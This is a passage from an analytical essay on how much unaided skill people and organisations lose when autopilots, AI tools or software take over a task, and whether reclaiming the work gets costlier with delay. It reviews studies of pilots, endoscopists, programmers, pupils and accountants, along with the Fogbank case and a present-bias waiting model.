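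The American regulator goes further, though also without legal force. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that is still active, recommends that every pilot be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand and that airlines identify suitable opportunities for it on ordinary flights. On a pilots' forum, bLizZuE's *AC 120-123* quotes a passage that encourages pilots to hand-fly whole departures and arrivals at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight. EASA mentions the American advice but says airlines should first carefully assess when such practice is appropriate.

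The binding rules are narrower. According to Informa Markets, the FAA already required airlines to train pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand, including stall recovery and flight without reliable airspeed, a fault that half of Casner's pilots struggled with. Leonidov notes that the rules require a proficiency check about once a year but no regular manual practice in between.

*Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, a late-2025 trade report from Halldale, covers a survey of about two dozen airlines. Respondents wrote that many airlines discourage or forbid hand-flying with passengers on board, and that pilots avoid it because any deviation will show up in the flight data that their employer monitors. The less experienced pilots practise least. If this is right, pilots whose skills have declined have more reason to avoid practising, because they are more likely to make deviations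 that their employer will see. These are managers' comments, though, and the report doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Does the cost rise with delay?

The studies of pilots support the claim that people who do a task less often do it less well, and that the gap can be large enough to matter. They don't show that reclaiming control gets harder with each month of delay. Casner's and Haslbeck's teams tested each pilot only once, and a single test cannot show whether skill is still declining or declined years ago and then levelled off.

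The law of forgetting and relearning from the joinery example shows why this matters. Suppose someone practises one week in twenty, and use the same rates as before (λ_A = 0.02 and λ_H = 0.1 a week). Her skill settles where average losses and gains balance:

0.95 × 0.02 × s = 0.05 × 0.1 × (1 − s)

This gives s of about 0.21, and her skill falls more than nine tenths of the way from full to that level within two years. She would then need about 21 weeks of relearning to reach 0.9, while an owner who does the books by hand one week in four would need at most 14. The person with little practice always needs longer to relearn, but after two years, further waiting adds almost nothing to that time.

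The rates are invented for a bookkeeper, so the numbers do not describe pilots, but the pattern may. Long-haul pilots still land two or three times a month and use a simulator four times a year, and recent practice predicted their accuracy better than hours on the aircraft type did. Their skill therefore looks more likely to stay at a low level than to decline steadily. Checking this would require testing the same pilots before they move to long-haul flying and every few months afterwards.

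Leonidov offers a curve that falls with time. He assumes exponential decay and sets the rate from a 30% loss of mental flying skills over four months, which he attributes to Casner and colleagues. They report no such loss and tested each pilot only once. Their paper includes a four-month interval, from the 1971 study, and a 30% figure for the share of differences in navigation errors that mind-wandering accounts for. Leonidov may have combined the two. His 30% loss implies a forgetting rate of about 0.02 a week, the same rate assumed for the joinery's owner, but it doesn't support that assumption because the paper he cites doesn't report the loss.

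Researchers have done even less work on the reclaiming cost, the effort it takes to regain the skill. *Degradation of Learned Skills* (Sitterley, 1974) compared ways of retraining experienced pilots who had gone four months without flying, using simulated landings of a space vehicle. It tested only one length of break, so it could not show how the effort grows as the break gets longer. Laboratory experiments come closer. A review by MITRE (2021), an American research organisation, describes one in which students with more initial training needed proportionately fewer attempts to regain their old level. In another, students practised keeping a moving target in line for either one hour or eight, then stopped for anything from a day to two years. Performance fell as the gap grew, and after two years those with eight hours of practice did no better than those with one. Airline pilots start with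 thousands of hours of experience, and none of the researchers who tested them measured how long they would need to get back to standard.

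## How much unaided skill do people lose when AI does the work?

An autopilot follows rules that engineers wrote in advance, so the studies of pilots apply to AI only by analogy. Since 2025, researchers have published tests of doctors, programmers and school pupils who used AI. The most discussed result comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks anything on the camera image that looks like an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The doctor still steers the instrument and decides what to remove, so the software takes over only part of the search.

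### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, the doctors then used the AI in some colonoscopies and not others, at random. The researchers compared only the unaided colonoscopies, from the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that all 19 doctors were experienced, with at least 2,000 colonoscopies each.

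The measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The drop of 6 percentage points is statistically significant, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

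*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) collects critics' objections to the colonoscopy study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is surprising if the doctors had become worse at spotting growths.

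The drop in adenoma detection did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In the raw counts, the odds of finding an adenoma after the AI was introduced were about 0.73 times what they had been before, and the adjusted figure is 0.69. Age and sex could have mattered a great deal, since the odds were 3.6 times as high in patients of 60 and over as in younger ones, and 1.8 times as high in men as in women, according to HMP Global Learning Network, another medical news site. A change in why patients came for a colonoscopy could still explain part of the drop.

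Chance may also have played a part. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had not expected the larger drops in centres with higher starting rates. If a centre's rate was unusually high by chance in the first three months, it would tend to fall in the next three, with or without AI.

Even if the drop is real, forgetting may not be the cause. If the doctors did half of their colonoscopies unaided, the law of forgetting and relearning, with the rates used for the joinery's owner, would leave them with 91% of their skill after 13 weeks and never less than 83%. But their detection rate fell by about a fifth. A detection rate is not the same as s, and the joinery's rates are invented, but people who practise every week should not forget that fast.

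Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they have to work without it. If so, the doctors still have their skill but are using less of it. They might then return to their earlier performance after a few days of paying attention, and this would take about as long after three years of using AI as after three months.

### After the software was switched off

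A Norwegian trial is relevant here because its doctors stopped using the AI altogether. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which does not require a laboratory result.

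| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps more often with the AI, and the experienced ones did not. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the periods before and after the AI was used. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, and the data are consistent with anything from 0.76 to 1.12. That range excludes a drop as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, although the two studies measured different outcomes. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain of 4 points almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each colonoscopy, because the three with the lowest starting rates did only 14 to 25 each in the last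 phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using the AI. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have kept their skills because the software wasn't helping them and they never relied on it. Margondai and colleagues cite an earlier randomised trial in which AI of this kind did not raise detection either.

The trial could also have missed a modest loss because three of the less experienced doctors did so few late colonoscopies. The less experienced group's patients were older in the last phase and less often had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were probably more polyps to find. These doctors were also still learning, and ordinary progress over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases could have hidden some forgetting. Individual results varied too. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's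 rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, but the samples were small enough for luck to explain much of both changes.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2026), a Japanese study, followed 53 doctors at one centre for three years after the centre introduced the software. In unaided colonoscopies, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, while those who started with low rates did not change, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The study had no comparison group that never used the AI, so it is unclear whether the doctors would have improved faster without it.

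### Cancer specialists over a year

A radiation treatment plan for cancer must direct enough of the dose at the tumour and as little as possible at the organs around it. For *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues spent a year in a North American hospital system that had begun to use AI to draft these plans. They worked with 42 doctors, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists (who draw up the plans), holding 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

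With the AI, planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better by the hospital's own measures. But the researchers noticed that one dosimetrist who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two. A senior doctor said his intuition was "rusting", meaning that he less often had an immediate sense that something in a plan was off. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

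This is the only one of these studies to follow the same professionals through a year of heavy use, and it gives a better account of how skill would be lost than any test score does. But its only evidence of lost skill is what people said about themselves and one informal exercise, in which "a couple of" dosimetrists made a plan without the AI and took longer than they used to. Ehsan and colleagues don't report how long planning took in the exercise or before. The study had no comparison group, and partway through the year the researchers changed the situation they were studying by adding a software feature that let staff see who had made earlier decisions and why.

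Some of the staff tried to protect their skills. One made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another had the team guess the AI's plan before running it, with a coffee for the closest guess. When a physicist asked for protected time to practise by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster." The time spent on manual practice was easy to see each week, but the hospital recorded nothing that would show its benefit.

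The cancer specialists and the Polish endoscopists were already good at the work when the AI arrived. The accountants in a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team had also started out skilled, but they had forgotten several routine tasks by the time they lost a program they had used for over ten years. Most controlled experiments on AI and skill have instead tested whether people learn a new skill when AI helps them from the start.

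### Skills that people never acquire

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. A randomly chosen half of the programmers had access to a chat assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the full solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz on the library without AI.

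In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used an AI assistant averaged 50% on a test, and those without it averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15%.) The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. The programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

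Watching the screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

| Use of the assistant | People | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
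| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked questions in order to understand scored about as well as those without AI, and the seven who asked only about concepts took only slightly longer than the four who had the assistant do everything. But the groups are tiny, and their members chose their own way of working. A programmer who is curious about a new library may both ask more questions and do better on a quiz. The random assignment supports the overall gap but does not support comparisons between the rows of the table.

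The programmers had at most 35 minutes with the library and took the quiz straight afterwards, so nobody knows whether the gap would last through a month of ordinary work. The assistant was a chat window, but programmers now often use agents that carry out whole tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with agents, because users have fewer questions to write. Both worked with Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, and the result does not help it sell that product.

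Schoolchildren show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes an experiment in maths lessons with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version that withheld the answer and gave hints their teachers had helped design. A third group had only their books and notes. In the practice sessions, the chatbot raised grades by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In the exam, which everyone sat without AI, pupils who had used the chatbot did 17% worse than the third group. Those who had used the tutor did about the same as the third group, despite their much higher practice grades.

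These experiments are the strongest evidence in this field because they randomly assigned who got the AI. But they do not show that the cost of taking a task back rises with delay. A programmer who never learned Trio has nothing to forget. Under the law of forgetting and relearning, she needs 23 weeks to reach a skill of 0.9 whether she starts today or in two years. She loses by waiting because she goes without the skill in the meantime, but cₜ does not change and g is zero.

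The effect of delay depends on how skilled a person was when she delegated the task. Someone halfway through her training, at a skill of 0.4, would need 18 weeks of relearning if she resumed at once and at most 23 if she waited, an increase of up to about 28%. An expert would need none at first but could eventually need the same 23 weeks. Skilled people therefore have the most to lose by waiting, but the experiments with pupils and new software libraries leave them out.

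### Giving up sooner

AI might also make unaided work feel harder without any loss of skill. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some worked on a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. They then lost the AI without warning and had three more problems to solve alone. A control group did all the problems unaided. Everyone could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty.

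| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one for skipping in the repeated experiment. Liu and colleagues recognised that the first result is too large, because they had dropped people who could not solve at least 3 of the 12 practice problems, and people in the AI group could have the assistant solve them. This excluded 41 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak solvers in the AI group. In the repeated experiment, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved narrowed from 16 points to 6.

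In that second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, against 76% for those who had asked for hints. The few who had not used the AI at all solved 89%, against 77% for the control group. Both had worked unaided, so that difference must come largely from the kind of people who chose not to use the AI. Some of the gap between people who took answers and people who took hints may have a similar cause, although all of them had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

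People don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, so this is not deskilling in the sense used for pilots. Some of the difference comes from missed practice, since the control group had just worked through a dozen problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that people also get used to having the answer in seconds, so working a problem out feels slow. Each use of the AI would make the next one more tempting. After a spell with the AI, 20 hours of relearning would feel longer to the joinery's owner, even if her skill had not changed. Her perceived cost of reclaiming the work could rise within days of delegating it, and would not need to keep rising after that.

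These results may not carry over well to someone's job. The participants earned a few dollars whether or not they tried, and they faced no penalty for skipping a problem. The researchers tested them within minutes of removing the AI, so the experiments don't show whether the reluctance lasts until the next day.

### People who learn from the AI

Using AI can also leave people better at working without it. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose software suggested replies during customer chats. With the software, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the newest and least skilled gained the most. During occasional outages, agents who had been using the software for some time still worked faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned better ways of handling conversations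 from it.

Outages are rare and short, and the agents had never stopped doing the task, since they read every suggestion and decided what to send, much like the programmers who had Trio explained to them. Other work has found neither gain nor loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI enabled consultants without technical training to do data science, but they lost that ability without it. The researchers compared the effect to an exoskeleton. Those consultants were no worse off than before, so taking the task back from the AI would be as hard for them as it would have been at the beginning.

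People who think the worry about lost skills is exaggerated usually point to pocket calculators. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' arithmetic and problem-solving skills. The larger one, by Hembree and Dessart (1986), included pencil-and-paper skills, so it covers what pupils could do unaided. It found an exception in the fourth grade, where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills. In the smaller one, by Ellington (2003), skills clearly improved when pupils could use calculators in the test. When they could not, the results were mixed, but calculators did no harm.

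The large body of research on calculators is reassuring, and it deserves more weight than a single colonoscopy study with 19 doctors. But it mostly concerns children whose teachers gave them calculators alongside ordinary lessons, which is closer to the Turkish tutor than to the unrestricted chatbot. Margondai and colleagues add that a calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the reasoning to the pupil, while a chatbot can do both. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support.

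They also cite a meta-analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The causation may run the other way, because people in cognitive decline are less likely to take up new devices. General cognitive health in old age is also different from the ability to do one's former job unaided.

### How long recovery takes

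Like the studies of pilots, none of the studies of AI has measured how much effort people need to get back to standard after delegating a task for different lengths of time. Budzyń and colleagues tested unaided work after only one length of exposure, three months, while the AI was still in use. Ehsan and colleagues followed people for a year but did not time them. The experiments with programmers and online volunteers lasted about an hour or less, and the pupils in Bastani and colleagues' study took their exam soon after the lessons.

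Studies that follow people for years are rare even for older tools. Margondai and colleagues mention one on satellite navigation, in which drivers who relied on it more had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. This suggests that loss can continue for longer than the Polish study could observe. But the drivers chose how much to use satellite navigation, and nobody tested how quickly they would have recovered by driving without it.

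Pedersen and colleagues came closest to measuring recovery, because they kept recording after they took the AI away. But they averaged each doctor's results over the whole last phase, which included at least 100 colonoscopies for seven of the 13 doctors. If a doctor missed more polyps in her first 20 unaided procedures and then returned to normal, the average would hardly change. Sorting the same registry records by date could reveal such a dip.

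Measuring how the cost grows would take a longer trial. Hospitals could withdraw the AI from some doctors after three months, others after a year and others after three years, then count the procedures each group needed to return to its earlier detection rate. That count is a reclaiming cost, and its increase from one group to the next would give g.

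## What do organisations lose besides individual skill?

The joinery's owner once kept the books herself, so she knows roughly what she is taking back. In a larger organisation, the people who have to take a task back may never have done it, and those who did may have left. Researchers interviewed staff at one accounting firm while this was happening there.

### Seven years with the software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm it calls AccComp, which has nearly 1,000 employees in Northern Europe and keeps accounts for other companies. One of its harder jobs is calculating depreciation, which spreads the cost of a building or machine over the years it is used. The country's accounting rules and tax rules allow different amounts, so accountants must track the difference for every asset. Otherwise, errors build up over the years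 and become hard to trace.

In 2008 the firm bought a program that did this for them. The accountants entered the price of each asset and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the figures, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It was specialised accounting software and not a modern AI model, but it took over the task just as thoroughly. In 2015 managers replaced it with a general accounting system that could not do the job, because they wanted the whole company on one platform. The accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. (An earlier paper on the same firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, says the program had been in use for over a decade, but the later paper gives both dates.)

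The accountants had not chosen this, and they asked for the old functions back. So the case shows what reclaiming a task involves, but not why people postpone it.

AccComp's accountants had forgotten how to calculate and report some depreciations. They also no longer knew everything the job involved. The old program had automatically allocated the differences between the accounting and tax figures, and after the switch nobody did this because nobody knew it was needed. According to the 2018 paper, this went on for two years. The accountants found out when clients and the tax agency asked why the balance sheets didn't match. AccComp had to pay consultants from the old program's maker to trace the errors and correct the tax reports, and one accountant believed the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions.

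The same ignorance had already done damage before the switch, when the firm was choosing features for the new system. The accountants could not say what they needed, and the allocation function was dropped as a "luxury feature". The joinery's owner could make a similar mistake, because her estimate of 20 hours covers only the steps she remembers. If the AI has been making an entry that she never had to make herself, she may not learn of it until the tax office tells her it is missing.

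### Why nobody noticed

The program made very few mistakes, so nothing prompted anyone to check. Queries from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped, and accountants answered the remaining ones by copying the text the program suggested. The program could also display explanations of its calculations, but they rarely read them. AccComp did see some risk and appointed one accountant to attend outside training and teach the others, but nobody tested what they still knew. One of the others recalled tuning out, since any change in the law would be in the next software update anyway.

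Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe two loops that reinforce each other. Accountants who trust the program pay less attention, lose skill and find the manual task more burdensome, which makes them rely on the program more. The firm gets more work done with the same staff, so its managers see no reason to insist on training. Professional accountants who reviewed this model found it convincing, but the researchers built it from interviews at one firm and have not tested it at another.

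### How they recovered

The accountants still had access to old client files in the program's offline version. They copied its tax forms into spreadsheets and reverse-engineered its logic. They read its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments and took outside courses, which managers now made compulsory. They also wrote their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, their skills were clearly improving.

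Nobody recorded how many hours this took. Only four interviewees had experienced the loss themselves, and they described it from memory. Two of the four had joined the firm around the time the program arrived and had never learned the harder parts of the job, so they were learning much of this for the first time.

The seven years may have mattered more because of staffing changes than because of forgetting. At the rates assumed for the joinery's owner, relearning after seven years takes little more than a week longer than after two. But during those seven years the firm hired people who never learned the task and let one person become responsible for keeping up with the rules. That person disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards. The decision to reclaim the task therefore sharply raised the reclaiming cost, just when the firm most needed someone who knew the work.

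It is also unclear whether AccComp was better off with the task back in human hands. The accounting manager said he could never undervalue know-how, but that margins in outsourced accounting are so thin that automation is the way to go. The firm later tried to build some of the lost automation into the new system.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

AccComp's staff could recover much of what they had lost because the tax rules, the program's manual and the old files were in writing. Tacit knowledge can't be recovered from documents. The best-known argument about losing it is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), which drew on the history of nuclear weapons and the recollections of people who had designed them.

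Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so store and copy in documents or computer files.

The physicists who began the Manhattan Project underestimated how much tacit knowledge the work would take. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously.

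MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them. MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify this claim, because later designers would at least know that the weapons can be built and would have the documents.

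The American weapons laboratories have since faced a milder version of the problem. Gusterson (2005) describes designers who were trying to train successors with computer simulations after nuclear testing ended. Part of the work was making sense of 1950s and 1960s test data that had been sitting in filing cabinets.

### A material the factory could no longer make

In the 1980s the United States produced a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for the W76 warheads on the navy's Trident missiles. Two decades later the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the warheads, needed the material again to refurbish them. According to the GAO, the US government's audit office, the NNSA spent $69 million on production problems with Fogbank, and the first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

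The auditors, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, explained that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that engineers at the Oak Ridge plant in Tennessee had tried for several years to reproduce the component and failed.

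Some disputed that lost knowledge was to blame. An NNSA spokesman told the newspaper that the department had not lost its crucial skills, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, argued that the audit showed terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The GAO's findings partly support the policy group, because the NNSA had foreseen trouble with Fogbank and drawn up a plan to deal with it, but had not carried the plan out properly. But the NNSA would probably not have needed such a plan if it had still known how to make the material. Lost knowledge and poor management probably both contributed to the $69 million cost, and nobody has worked out how much each added.

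Fogbank also differs from a delegated task because production ended and no machine took over the work. The parallel with the joinery is that most of the damage happened on particular dates, when people retired without having written down what they knew or taught anyone else. The NNSA might have paid far less if it had restarted production while a few of them were still there, but one case with one gap can't show how much less.

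### How fast do organisations forget?

Economists have tried to measure organisational forgetting in factories, where output per worker rises with experience. The usual method treats experience as a stock. Let Kₜ be a shipyard's experience in month t, qₜ the number of ships it builds that month, and d the share of its experience that it loses each month:

Kₜ = (1 − d)Kₜ₋₁ + qₜ

A shipyard needs fewer hours of labour per ship as its accumulated experience, K, grows. If d, the rate at which that experience loses value, is zero, old experience counts as much as new. If d is large, a yard that slows production soon needs about as many hours per ship as a new yard.

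The standard case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, by the blogger kingcnut, cites two estimates of d. Argote, Beckman and Epple put it at 15% to 25% a month in 1990, and Peter Thompson later put it at 3% to 6%. The table shows what these rates would mean for a yard that stopped building altogether. Its last column assumes that every doubling of experience cuts the hours per ship by a fifth, a round figure chosen for illustration.

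| Experience lost each month | Months until half is gone | Experience left after a year | Hours per ship after a year, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 | 69% | 1.1 times |
| 6% | 11 | 48% | 1.3 times |
| 15% | 4.3 | 14% | 1.9 times |
| 25% | 2.4 | 3% | 3.0 times |

The forgetting rate assumed for the joinery's owner, 2% a week, is about 8% a month, between the two estimates. A yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year only at 6% a month, though the post says that Thompson's figures imply this. Losing half its experience adds only about a quarter to the hours a yard needs per ship, because it learns the most from its first few ships. The extra hours have a ceiling, as they did for the owner's relearning, because a yard that has forgotten everything needs no more hours per ship than it did for its first ships. According to the post, that was about eight times as many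 as at its best.

Thompson is more doubtful than the post suggests. In the abstract of *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007), he writes that rates of forgetting are much smaller than earlier researchers reported and "may well be zero". He used records in the US National Archives to control for changes in what the yards were building. Without that control, the temporary slowdown when a yard switches to a different type of ship would be counted as forgetting.

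Some of the apparent learning is also in doubt. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found that output per worker at Calship, one of the largest yards, rose as the yard acquired more equipment and as the quality of its ships fell, measured by their likelihood of developing dangerous fractures. If workers became faster partly because they had more equipment and did hastier work, neither their speed nor any later loss of it is a good measure of what the yard knew.

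Some evidence comes from outside shipbuilding. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* studied 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car maker and found that forgetting affected the gains from those projects. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is forgetting a problem?*, an overview for general readers, reports that some economists think firms forget enough in a recession to hurt the wider economy.

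None of these estimates measures the cost of reclaiming control. The wartime yards kept working throughout, and the economists inferred forgetting from changes in their output. They did not measure how many hours a yard would need to restart after closing for one, two or five years. A software firm or hospital also has far fewer people doing any one task than a shipyard does, so its knowledge is more likely to depend on two or three of them.

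### Routines

An organisation can have skilled people and still be unable to do the work because it has lost the arrangements that let them do it together. At AccComp, one accountant who had mainly done general bookkeeping, with some depreciation work, now spent most of her time on depreciation, so someone had to take over the rest of her work. The firm also had to decide who would check the spreadsheets and who would help with difficult cases. Previously, the team leader had told people what was right. After the switch, the head of the unit wanted the team to find the answers itself and go to the leader last.

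The problem is more acute in hospitals when their computers fail. In May 2024 a ransomware attack cut off Ascension, a large American hospital chain, from its electronic records, and its staff kept notes on paper for weeks. Doctors and nurses still know medicine during an outage, but staff have to take prescriptions to the pharmacy, look up allergies and write handovers for the next shift, all of which the computers had made unnecessary. The hospital needs paper forms and enough people to do this work.

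This part of the difficulty depends mainly on preparation. A hospital that keeps printed forms on every ward and practises with them twice a year can go back to paper about as easily ten years after buying its computer system as one year after. If it stops practising, the forms go out of date, and more and more of its nurses have never filled one in. An outage is an imperfect model for reclaiming a task, because everybody expects the computers to come back. Staff can work long hours and postpone routine appointments for a few weeks, but not permanently.

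AccComp had no such fallback. Its managers removed the program before anyone had tried to calculate a year's depreciation without it. Doing the calculations both with and without the program for one tax year would have meant more work at first, but it would probably have exposed the missing allocations before the tax agency did.

### When the last people leave

The joinery's cost rose by a third in the week its office assistant left. A larger firm has some protection because several people know the work, but it gradually loses that protection if it stops training new people. Suppose each person who knows a task has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody new learns it.

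| Years without training anyone | Chance that nobody is left, starting with one person | Chance that nobody is left, starting with four |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 60% |

With four people, the yearly risk of losing the last one starts at 1 in 10,000 and reaches about 5% after ten years. A manager who looks only at the first five years of this risk would conclude that waiting does almost no harm. A single person's relearning time, by contrast, grows fastest at the start.

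The figures are invented, and they assume that people leave independently of one another, which is often untrue. A whole team may retire within a few years because the firm hired them at the same time, or resign together when a manager changes their jobs.

Reclaiming control from AI also starts to get harder before the last expert leaves. If a newcomer needs three years of working beside an expert, and the last expert retires in ten years, the firm has to hire someone by year seven. Each month of delay after that takes a month from their time together, even though the expert still works there and the firm still appears to have the skill.

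Delegation makes it easy to miss that date, because juniors usually learn on simpler cases, and those are often automated first. Two of AccComp's accountants were legally responsible for many clients' asset records while the program did the work that would have taught them the job. As they became more senior, the firm's staff looked more experienced on paper each year, but the two accountants did not gain the experience that usually comes with seniority.

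How much the cost of reclaiming control rises depends on whether anybody outside the organisation still knows the work. AccComp could hire consultants from the program's maker, but the NNSA had no outside source of expertise on Fogbank. Even when a program's maker can help, it may charge more once its customers can't manage without it, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues warn that a firm that loses the skill also loses bargaining power. Outside expertise can also disappear. If most accounting firms delegate the same task at about the same time, they can hire specialists from one another for a while, but eventually no firm will have any left.

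So far, companies that have publicly taken work back from AI have mostly done so where people are easy to hire. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people again after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered, though the AI kept much of the work. That year, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs because of a new voice bot, then reversed the decision within weeks.

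Neither case shows that delay made the return more expensive. The bank had let hardly anyone go, and Klarna had waited little more than a year, in a trade where many people still answer customers' questions. Each company also went back only once, so its costs can't be compared with those of returning sooner or later. A better test would be a company that takes back a task after five or ten years, when few people elsewhere still do it.

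## When does a naive person postpone reclaiming forever?

With a constant cost, the joinery's owner keeps putting off taking back the books because next week always looks slightly better than this week. When the cost rises, every week of waiting makes the job bigger, but whether that ends the delay depends on how fast the cost rises.

### The waiting rule

The rule worked out here combines the endless horizon of O'Donoghue and Rabin's 2000 model with the changing costs of their 1999 article.

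Reclaiming the task in period t costs cₜ at once and brings a stream of gains worth V = δv/(1 − δ). To someone with present bias, the choices in period t are worth

acting now: βV − cₜ

acting next period: βδ(V − cₜ₊₁)

She waits if acting next period is worth more. Collecting the costs on one side gives cₜ − βδcₜ₊₁ > β(1 − δ)V, and since (1 − δ)V is the same as δv, this becomes

cₜ − βδcₜ₊₁ > βδv

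The left side is how much lighter the job feels if she postpones it to next period. The right side is the value, seen from today, of the one period of control she gives up. Because she is naive, she assumes she will carry out the plan.

If the cost grows steadily, cₜ₊₁ is (1 + g)cₜ, and she waits whenever

cₜ > βδv / (1 − βδ(1 + g))

With β = 0.7, δ = 0.99 and v = 1 hour a week, growth of 2% a week raises the limit only from 2.26 hours to 2.36. The growth therefore changes her decision only for chores between those two lengths, a range of about six minutes, which she now does at once instead of postponing.

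Because of the limit, an innocent delay can also become permanent. Suppose a task would take two hours to reclaim, and the time needed grows by 2% a week. The owner would do it this Friday. But if she falls ill and comes back nine weeks later, the job takes 2.39 hours, just over the limit, and she puts it off every week from then on.

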